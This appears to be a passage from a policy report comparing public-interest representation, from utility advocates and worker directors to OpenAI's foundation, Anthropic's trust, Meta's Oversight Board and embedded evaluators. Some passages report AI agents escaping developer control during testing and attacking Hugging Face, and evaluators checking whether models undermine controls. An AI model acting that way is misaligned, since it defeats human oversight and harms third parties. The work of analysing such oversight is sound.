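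The largest case shows how much people can disagree about whether customers got a good deal. In 1999 Florida Power & Light agreed to cut its charges by $350 million a year and share some of its revenue with customers, whose refunds averaged another $73 million a year. The commission's staff had calculated that cuts of $515 million or more were possible. Littlechild still thinks customers did well, because the commission had spent years letting the company use its surplus to write off assets instead of lowering prices. The commission had decided to continue this practice just three months before the agreement, and the Public Counsel had objected.

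An advocate can offer a company things that a commission cannot, such as a promise not to appeal or ask for another price cut for three years. It can also trade one issue for another. In 1992 the telephone company Centel accepted $1.1 million a year less than the commission had provisionally granted it. Littlechild infers that the company wanted to remove possible objections to its planned merger. A representative of AI users could make similar deals, such as dropping a demand for longer tests in return for lower subscription prices.

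Large industrial users did particularly well from some of the Florida settlements, which divided refunds and price cuts according to how much electricity customers used rather than their peak demand, the commission's normal basis. Littlechild estimates that this change cost households about $118 million, or 10% of what they received. By his estimate, households were still better off, because they would have received much less without the settlements.

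Future customers had a weaker position. A $54 million refund in 1987 depended partly on postponing a review that might have raised prices. The review concerned depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on power stations. *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation* estimates from Florida's records that the advocate and the companies both cared more about the immediate price change than about later prices. An advocate needs successes it can announce this year, and people who will become customers in ten years cannot complain. Someone representing the public to an AI developer would face the same temptation to accept a visible benefit now and leave a risk for later.

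The commission can also approve a settlement over the advocate's objection. In 2025 Florida Power & Light reached a settlement whose signatories included industrial users, retailers, Walmart, petrol-station chains and federal agencies, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Order No. PSC-2026-0117-FOF-EI* (2026). The Office of Public Counsel refused to sign and, with four other groups, filed a rival proposal, the *Joint Motion to Approve Customer Majority Parties' Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2025). The commission unanimously approved the company's version, which E&E News' *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement* puts at an extra $6.9 billion over four years. Some commissioners said they were concerned that the office was not a party to it.

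Not all household customers accept that Florida's Office of Public Counsel speaks for them. In 2013 the office signed an agreement with Duke Energy about two nuclear plants that customers were still paying for, one that had closed and one that the company never built. WFSU (2013) reported that several consumer advocates asked the commission to wait and hear from more of the people affected. The state legislature appoints the Public Counsel, so customers who dislike a deal can complain to their legislators but cannot vote the Public Counsel out.

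### The Citizens Utility Board of Illinois

In 1983, the Illinois legislature set up the Citizens Utility Board, a non-profit association that represents utility customers. Customers can choose to join, and members support it with contributions and elect its board, so they can vote out the people who represent them. Ralph Nader had promoted the idea during the 1970s.

The association recruited through leaflets that the law required utilities to enclose with their bills, so it could reach every customer without paying for a mass mailing. Customers who threw the leaflet away would still benefit from any price cut, so they could free-ride. But asking everyone cost so little that the association could manage with contributions from a small minority.

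Small contributions from users could also pay for oversight of an AI developer. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users gave $5 a year, they would raise $60 million, enough for the imaginary monitoring body with 150 staff. If only 0.06% gave, which was the turnout in Facebook's last vote, they would raise about $3.6 million, still more than Florida's Public Counsel had to spend.

The Citizens Utility Board in Illinois lost its access to utilities' billing envelopes because of a California case. California's utility commission had decided that the spare space in Pacific Gas and Electric's billing envelopes belonged to customers, and let a consumer group called TURN use it several times a year. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated the company's freedom of speech, because the state could not force a company to distribute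 the views of a group that opposed it. A federal appeals court applied the ruling to the Illinois law in 1987. Illinois later let the board put leaflets in some of the state's own large mailings, but these went to different people and did not arrive with an electricity bill, which would have reminded customers why they might want to join.

An American law requiring ChatGPT to display a membership appeal from an AI users' association would probably meet the same objection. A requirement to display only a short notice that the association exists might survive, because courts allow governments more freedom to require plain factual disclosures. A developer could also carry the appeal voluntarily, but it could stop if the association became troublesome.

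The association survived the loss of the envelopes, and Fremeth and colleagues count it as Illinois's consumer advocate. In 2006 the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an extra $337 million a year and a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission allowed 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% its own staff had recommended. It did not accept the expert's figure but did comment on the value of the association's approach. One case cannot show what the commission would have done without the expert, but members' contributions did pay for work that no member could have done alone.

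### Consumer representatives in insurance

Insurance regulators have tried several ways of hearing from consumers. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz examined them in a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). He had been a consumer representative at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, where state regulators meet to draft model laws. This gave him a close view of the work but also a stake in its reputation. He concluded that such programmes can counter the industry's influence, and that much depends on their design. He relied on case histories rather than the kind of statistical comparison attempted in the utility studies.

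The association of commissioners pays its consumer representatives' expenses and lets them speak at its meetings, but they have no vote. They can influence a model law by pointing out a problem the commissioners have missed, or by embarrassing the commissioners in front of reporters. The representatives cannot appeal if the commissioners hear them out and change nothing.

Texas and California give consumers stronger rights. In Texas, a public office with its own lawyers takes part in proceedings about insurance rates and rules, much as a utility advocate does. In California, voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988, which allows any person to challenge an insurer's proposed rates. A challenger who makes a substantial contribution to the decision can recover reasonable fees, and in a rate case the insurer pays them.

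California's rule reduces free-riding because whoever does the work gets paid. The challenger must still pay in advance and risks receiving nothing, so the rule suits specialist groups better than a single policyholder. It also rewards disputes that end in a decision, so a group could earn a good income by challenging rates while neglecting a dangerous practice that no rate case covers. For AI, a similar rule could pay whoever finds a serious fault in a developer's safety report, as long as someone independent decides which faults are serious.

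### Germany's reform of 1994

Worker directors sit on a company's board, unlike consumer advocates, who argue with the company from outside. German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. Under codetermination, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees and half of it in companies with more than 2,000.

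Comparing companies with and without worker directors would mostly mean comparing large companies with small ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining avoided this problem in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) by using a change in the law. Until August 1994, even stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees had to give workers a third of the board seats. The reform abolished this requirement for small stock corporations founded afterwards, but existing ones had to keep their worker directors.

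So a company founded in July 1994 had worker directors and one founded that September did not need them, although the two were probably similar otherwise. Because older companies may differ from younger ones for other reasons, the study made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which had never needed worker directors at that size. Any difference between older and younger stock corporations that did not appear among limited liability companies was probably due to the worker directors.

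Economists had long predicted that worker directors would discourage investment. Suppose a machine costs $10 million and will bring in $11 million. Once it is installed, workers with more power could demand $2 million of the proceeds in higher wages, leaving the owners with a loss of $1 million. Owners who expected this would not buy the machine.

Jäger and his co-authors found the reverse. Companies with worker directors had more capital, in total and per worker. Having worker directors did not raise wages or workers' share of the profits. The companies outsourced less work and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce. They found no clear effect on profitability. Workers may have used their seats to ask for investment that would secure their jobs, or regular meetings may have given owners and workers more confidence in each other.

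The design is convincing, but its results apply to fairly small companies in which workers held a minority of the seats. Equal representation could work differently. In a 2004 study of large German companies, Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that the stock market valued companies where workers held half the seats about 31% below those where they held a third. The law assigns companies to these groups mainly by size, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them. It also measures only the companies' value to shareholders, not whether workers were better off.

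### Evidence from Finland and Norway

Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies affected by the law with smaller ones, before and after it took effect. The law did not change how many workers resigned, although fewer should have left if having a say in the company made them happier. Job security, health and wages improved slightly at most, while productivity and companies' chances of survival rose a little. In interviews and surveys, people involved described representation mainly as a way of sharing information rather than a source of power.

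In Norway, people who work for companies with worker directors earn more and have steadier incomes. In 2020, Christine Blandhol and colleagues studied whether the directors were the reason. They found that such companies also tend to be larger and more unionised, both of which go with better pay. Among companies of similar size and unionisation, worker directors made little or no difference.

### Why worker directors changed so little

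Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the research on codetermination in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022). Most studies found that it had either no effect or a small positive effect on workers and companies. The review also looked at national reforms since the 1960s and found no effect on the wider economy or on relations between employers and workers.

The laws give workers little authority. Worker directors with a third of the seats cannot outvote the rest of the board, and even in Germany's largest companies the shareholders' side can break a tie. Workers in these countries also had other ways to be heard before the laws took effect. Wages are often set in negotiations between unions and employers' associations, so a worker director has few opportunities to raise them. She can learn about a planned closure earlier and argue against it, which matters to the people whose jobs are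 at risk but may not show up in average pay.

None of these studies measured whether worker directors prevent harm to outsiders, which matters most for AI. Volkswagen is a discouraging example. Employees elected half of its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony appointed two more members. Yet researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions by testing cars on the road, which led the company to admit in 2015 that its diesel cars cheated in official tests. One scandal cannot show that worker directors never notice wrongdoing, but Volkswagen's workers depended on sales of those cars for their income, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no vote in choosing the board.

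### What carries over to AI developers

Utility advocates have unusually good working conditions. The company is a local monopoly, so its customers cannot leave, and all of them want lower prices. The commission has to set a rate, and the advocate can show afterwards that it brought the rate down. AI users, by contrast, can switch to another chatbot, and they disagree about what they want from it. Most pay nothing, so an advocate could not win them a refund.

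An AI advocate would most need a regulator that had to answer it. Utility advocates have influence because a commission must decide on the evidence and a court can check that it did. The European Commission and Australia's planned regulator are the most likely places to start. An advocate could have an automatic right to see what developers file with the regulator, to propose an investigation, and to appeal if the regulator refused without good reason. Ayres and Braithwaite's plan for a third party in regulation gives a public-interest group similar rights. Where no regulator makes binding decisions about AI, an advocate could publish criticism but would have no decision to appeal.

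Some conditions for advocates are more favourable in AI than in electricity. Fremeth and colleagues found that advocates had more effect on utilities with a larger share of their state's market, probably because a small office concentrates on the biggest targets. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a modest staff could follow all of them. But the staff would have to work in many venues. Katz and Schneider (2020) describe how utility advocates now also attend working groups, task forces, legislative hearings and press conferences, and AI policy is already spread over at least as many places.

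The measured successes also concern money. A lower return on equity is easy to measure, but the studies did not test whether advocates made power stations safer. An advocate who won AI users a cheaper subscription could make AI less safe if the developer cut testing to make up for the lost revenue. Her mandate would have to put safety first, and she would need results to report other than price cuts, such as faults the developer had repaired because she found them.

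Employees would be much easier to organise than users, because the payroll could serve as their electoral register. The European evidence suggests that a few worker directors would neither ruin the company nor restrain it much. If the German result held for AI developers, worker directors might lead the company to invest more, which would mean more data centres and larger models. That should concern people who want worker directors in order to slow development.

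European studies may understate what worker directors could do in the United States, where employees have fewer other ways to be heard. AI engineers also differ from German factory workers, since many own shares in their company and could easily find another job. Ferreras's second chamber, with a veto over major decisions, would give employees far more power than a third of the seats, so the German results cannot show what effect it would have. Where worker directors are a minority, their most useful power might be the right to take a serious safety concern to a regulator without the other directors' permission.

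## Case reports: trusts, foundations and boards set up to guard the public interest

Electricity customers and German employees got their representatives by law, but AI developers have mostly designed their own oversight. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, a trust elects directors at Anthropic, and in autumn 2026 both companies began to give outside evaluators access to their internal systems. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts, has a longer public record than any of these arrangements.

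### OpenAI's non-profit and November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. When it needed more money, it created for-profit subsidiaries and sold shares in them, capping what investors could earn and leaving the non-profit's board in charge. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a non-profit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity, but its directors chose their own successors, so the public had no part in appointing or dismissing them.

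On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote. But most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered them jobs. Microsoft also supplied the computers OpenAI depended on, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing them would leave the company's work "effectively paralyzed". He returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

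Many employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares, and outside investors began to pull out of the deal during the crisis. The sale went ahead in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had explained itself or had only delayed the release of a dangerous model. The episode does show that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if the employees and the main supplier refuse to accept the decision. TIME reported in 2024 that two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later wrote that self-regulation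 would be unenforceable without outside oversight.

### Why an attorney general can sue for the public

If a woman leaves $1 million in trust for her two grandchildren and the trustee spends it on himself, the grandchildren can sue. They know who they are, and each has $500,000 to recover. A charity for humanity has about eight billion beneficiaries and owes none of them a specific sum. Charities in general don't owe specific sums to individual beneficiaries, because a charitable trust has to benefit the public or some indefinite part of it.

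In American states, usually only the attorney general and a non-profit's own directors can go to court over the directors' duties. The attorney general acts for beneficiaries who could never organise to monitor the directors themselves. This lets someone hold directors to account without allowing every beneficiary to sue, which might lead a charity to spend its money on lawyers instead of its purpose. The arrangement comes from England, where the Crown protected charities. In California, the attorney general can also authorise a private person to bring the case, so a patients' group would first need the attorney general's consent.

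Voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so each answers to the people of only one state, although OpenAI promised to benefit all of humanity.

### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI later wanted to remove the cap on profits and give investors ordinary shares. Its first plan would also have ended the non-profit's control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. This is probably the clearest case so far of a public representative changing an AI developer's plans.

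The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
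- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the papers that its directors regularly receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives notice before any significant change in governance.

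The second condition is much stricter than the law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors balance safety against profit. The fifth is weak because all the other Foundation directors may also sit on the company's board. Those who do, including Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, supervise decisions they helped to make.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that after a year and a half of investigation he had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California. That promise does more for Californians than for humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI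 and Anthropic, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California's dependence on these two companies gives its attorney general a reason to treat them leniently, though Bonta sued OpenAI a year later.

The Foundation has a financial interest too. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and the Foundation still owns 26%, a delay that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the Foundation $5.2 billion. Its directors could sincerely regard that as a loss to humanity, since the money would otherwise pay for medical research and other grants.

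In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board and its safety committee. The Foundation announced that he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

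His career shows how few people there are to choose from. He led safety research at OpenAI until 2021, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, and still advises the American government's centre for AI standards. While he serves on OpenAI's board, he will take no part in any of the centre's model evaluations or its work on OpenAI, so the government has lost some of his expertise.

A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board points out in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that OpenAI's safety committee does not publish its decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often it has ordered a change or refused to. Its power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents responsible were running on experimental models during a test. The committee may also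 review how OpenAI develops its models, but it can hardly act on a problem that the company has not noticed. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the Foundation that is supposed to restrain it. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about this. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

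Charity law helped Bonta negotiate over who would control OpenAI. In a dispute about unsafe testing, however, he relied on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to ordinary companies as well as charities.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement separately. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change the practices at issue and give up any profits from them, which could cost it far more.

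No court has yet ruled on the suit's allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had cooperated with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to find out what happened.

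In September Bonta had said he was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He could use the same general laws against Anthropic, but it has no charity for him to supervise. It has been a for-profit company from the start, and it set up its own body to guard the public interest.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

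Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it acknowledges that this status does not make its directors answerable to the public. In 2023 it therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are meant to gain the power to elect most of the board.

Anthropic picked the first trustees of its trust for their knowledge of AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Since then the trustees have elected one another to one-year terms. Users, employees and the public have no part in choosing them. The trustees own no shares in the company, so they lose nothing personally if a delay lowers its value. The current chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. In early 2025 two of the five seats were empty because the trust had not replaced trustees who had left.

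When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it explained that the trustees advise its leaders and receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. But they cannot halt a release, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To do either, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them, which could take too long if the release were a week away. The directors they choose also owe duties to shareholders. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, thought these duties made a repeat of OpenAI's crisis very unlikely. That reassures investors, but it also makes the trust less able to guard the public interest.

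In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise not to train or release models until it had adequate safety measures. Its chief scientist said the promise no longer made sense for one company while competitors raced ahead. The trustees could have advised against the change or threatened to replace directors over it, but they could not veto it.

It is also unclear who would act if the trustees neglected their work. Anthropic's legal advisers said that the company could sue them, as could shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift* objects that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but probably not trustees who allowed a risky, profitable release.

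Under the rules TIME described in 2024, shareholders with a large enough majority of the voting shares could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the design turned out badly. Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion between them, but Israel said their shares carried no votes and so could not count towards the majority.

### What a stock-market listing would change

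Anthropic's filings for a stock-market listing describe a board of seven directors. The trust elects three and other shareholders elect three, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust also nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must approve that director's appointment or removal.

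The trust's majority therefore depends on one seat over which the founders have a veto. If the committee accepted only nominees loyal to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the trust could rely on three of the seven directors, too few to dismiss him. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that stock exchange rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the committee. The trust's formal power therefore allows an executive to help choose who fills the seat its majority depends on.

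The seven founders also control the other elected seats. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that their joint company, Founder LLC, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that each founder has one vote on how to use it. A majority of the founders decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so any four of them can outvote all other investors combined. If the 2024 override rule carries over to the listed company and counts this share, public investors could not invoke the rule without the founders. This would protect the trust from public investors but make it more dependent on the founders, whom it is supposed to check.

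A listing would still help outsiders, because Anthropic would have to publish regular accounts and describe its main risks. Shareholders would also need a much smaller stake to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. However, the share price would show every day what investors thought of the company's caution. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable plans, but Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

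### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board began work in 2020, after Mark Zuckerberg suggested a kind of supreme court for Facebook. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own and has 21 from around the world. Meta is the board's only funder, but it pays through a separate trust, to which it contributed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta therefore cannot respond to an unwelcome decision by immediately stopping salaries, but it can decline to add more money when the trust runs out.

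Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular posts. For example, the board overruled Meta's removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. The board's advice on general policy is not binding, but a committee tracks how Meta responds to each recommendation and publishes the results.

The board received more than a million appeals from users in 2021, its first full year, according to its annual report. It decided 20 cases, so a user's chance of a ruling was less than one in 50,000. The board overturned Meta's decision in 14 of the 20, but it picks difficult cases, so this does not mean that Meta gets 70% of its decisions wrong. The board also made 86 recommendations, which can help people who never appealed, because a rule change applies to every post.

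Its most prominent case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date, and required the company to choose a proper penalty itself within six months. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

The board could see little of Facebook's internal workings. In the same year, newspaper reports based on leaked documents revealed the extent of cross-check, a system that gave well-known users extra protection when their posts broke the rules. The board had asked about it and later complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised Meta for making these changes hastily but could not block them, because its binding power covers only particular posts. The founding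 member who wrote for Just Security also denounced the changes in public, so Meta's money had not stopped her from criticising the company.

A body that acts only on appeals would be better suited to complaints about a chatbot's answers than to break-ins by AI agents, because the people affected by a break-in may not hear about it.

### The evaluators promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this access. Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face went wrong much earlier in development.

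Anthropic began in October with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received laptops, office space and a level of access to internal systems comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may ask it to leave out only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR may tell readers if it thinks a cut was unjustified.

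This access is unusual among Anthropic's arrangements. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest and must ask Anthropic before it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. They still depend on Anthropic for access, which it can withdraw, though a law could guarantee that access.

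OpenAI followed a month later with short pilots by four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on later models, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has only six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire will look inside models during training, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more of a technical consultant than a monitor.

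Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who knew about a concealed incident would therefore have to raise it with her employer's knowledge, and many would keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat.

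OpenAI may also withhold some information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is embarrassing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is useful because readers will at least know where information is missing.

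OpenAI argues that nobody has yet set standards for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee who could not read the company's messages or talk freely to colleagues would struggle to do her job. It is too early to judge the results, because Apollo's four months cannot end before March 2027.

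| Body | Who chooses its members | Financial tie to the company | What it may see | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | Owns a large stake | Company board papers, through the safety committee's chair | Releases, and it can replace the company's directors |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | Trustees hold no shares | Advance notice of major changes | Nothing directly, but it elects directors |
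| Meta's Oversight Board | The board's own members | Meta pays, through a separate trust | Case files and Meta's answers | Decisions on particular posts |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic selects METR | None allowed, by Anthropic's criteria | About what the company's risk assessors see | Nothing |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI selects the organisations | They disclose conflicts of interest | Agreed models, records and staff | Nothing |

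### Guardians who answer to nobody

Users, workers and the public choose none of the people in the table. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School raise a related objection to OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026). Investors supply the money, but people they did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter worry that these guardians will overreach and damage both the business and the cause, whereas critics usually fear that such guardians will give in to investors.

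Fried and Reiter call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in territories under Israeli control. Several US state pension funds sold their Unilever shares, and Unilever eventually transferred the local rights to a business that continued the sales. The shareholders had lost money, and the board had failed to stop the sales. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the attempt to remove Altman put the company at risk and most of the directors left, followed later by several safety researchers.

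Their examples show that a guardian can fail and cause large losses, but they count mainly the losses to investors. Guardians sometimes have to impose such losses to do their job. A delay that costs shareholders $1 billion and saves users $12 billion is a success, even though the shareholders would vote against it. The harm to OpenAI's mission also arose partly because the board had too little real power to overcome resistance from employees and Microsoft.

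Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure in one respect, because investors can override the trust if enough of them agree. They call this a "kill switch" and acknowledge that it may weaken the trust's work on safety. It would make the trustees accountable to investors, who mostly gain from faster development. OpenAI's Foundation answers to two attorneys general, at least for its use of charitable assets. That is closer to what dispersed stakeholders need, though elected officials with many other duties are unlikely to notice a safety committee that does too little.

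People who want more caution still have reason to take the objection seriously, because outsiders cannot dismiss a lazy trustee any more than an overzealous one. A committee of users, workers and citizens with the power to remove trustees would address this without giving investors control.

### The drift towards profit

*Amoral Drift* predicts the opposite failure, in which companies gradually abandon their missions. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase to describe companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a buyer offers a high price for a clean company because he plans to make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility and sells. Managers who fear such a takeover may start polluting to prevent it.

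OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by protecting their boards from shareholders. The chapter argues that the boards instead needed protection from key engineers and suppliers. These are scarce, and start-ups have little cash, so they pay them partly in shares. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want a higher share price as much as any investor does. They can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their computers, whereas an unhappy ordinary shareholder can only vote, sue or sell.

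The events at OpenAI fit this account, but the chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about people's motives. Employees may have supported Altman to protect their shares, but also out of loyalty or because the board had not given them a convincing reason for dismissing him. Money does not explain all the later events either. Anthropic refused to let the American defence department use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by calling the company a supply chain risk. However, OpenAI removed its cap on profits in 2025, and Anthropic weakened its safety promise a few months later because of its competitors, both changes in the direction the chapter predicts.

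A guardian could reduce the risk of a revolt by making smaller demands. An employee has much less reason to resign over a month's delay than over the loss of a chief executive she trusts. The safety committee could impose such a delay by using its power to halt a release.

The chapter suggests paying employees for safety as well as growth. Suppose an engineer will receive 10,000 shares worth $100 each, but only half as many if a serious accident occurs within three years. A rushed release would raise the share price by 5%, worth about $50,000 to her. If it also made an accident ten percentage points more likely, her expected loss would also be about $50,000, so she would no longer gain from rushing. Somebody would have to decide what counted as a serious accident, and the chapter argues that an outside body like Anthropic's trust would be more trustworthy than a company's board. It also acknowledges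 that some kinds of damage may take decades to appear, long after the engineer has sold her shares, and that whoever decided could not correct this flaw.

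## Case reports: employees, unions, users, claimants and public bodies

Employees can put pressure on an AI developer by signing a joint letter, even without a board seat or shares tied to safety. Three such letters drew wide attention between 2023 and 2026, and their demands were very different.

### Three letters from employees

| | OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
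|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Over 700 of about 770 employees | 13 current and former staff, 11 from OpenAI | More than 1,200 employees of several companies |
| Addressed to | OpenAI's board | AI companies | The American government |
| Demand | Altman's return and the board's resignation | Protection for staff who warn of risks | International tools for slowing AI research |
| Threat | To leave for Microsoft | None | None |

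Free-riding hardly affected the first letter. A threat to resign works only if most people join it, unlike the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough and everyone else can wait. Signing also became safer as the list grew, because OpenAI could have dismissed ten signatories but not 700. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too. The staff had a lot to lose if Altman stayed away, because a share sale was pending, and they risked little by threatening to follow him, because Microsoft was offering jobs. The board had told them so little that they could not judge whether its decision served the public.

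OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024, after the press reported them. "A Right to Warn", a letter signed by Kokotajlo and 12 others, six of them anonymously, asked all AI companies to abandon such agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

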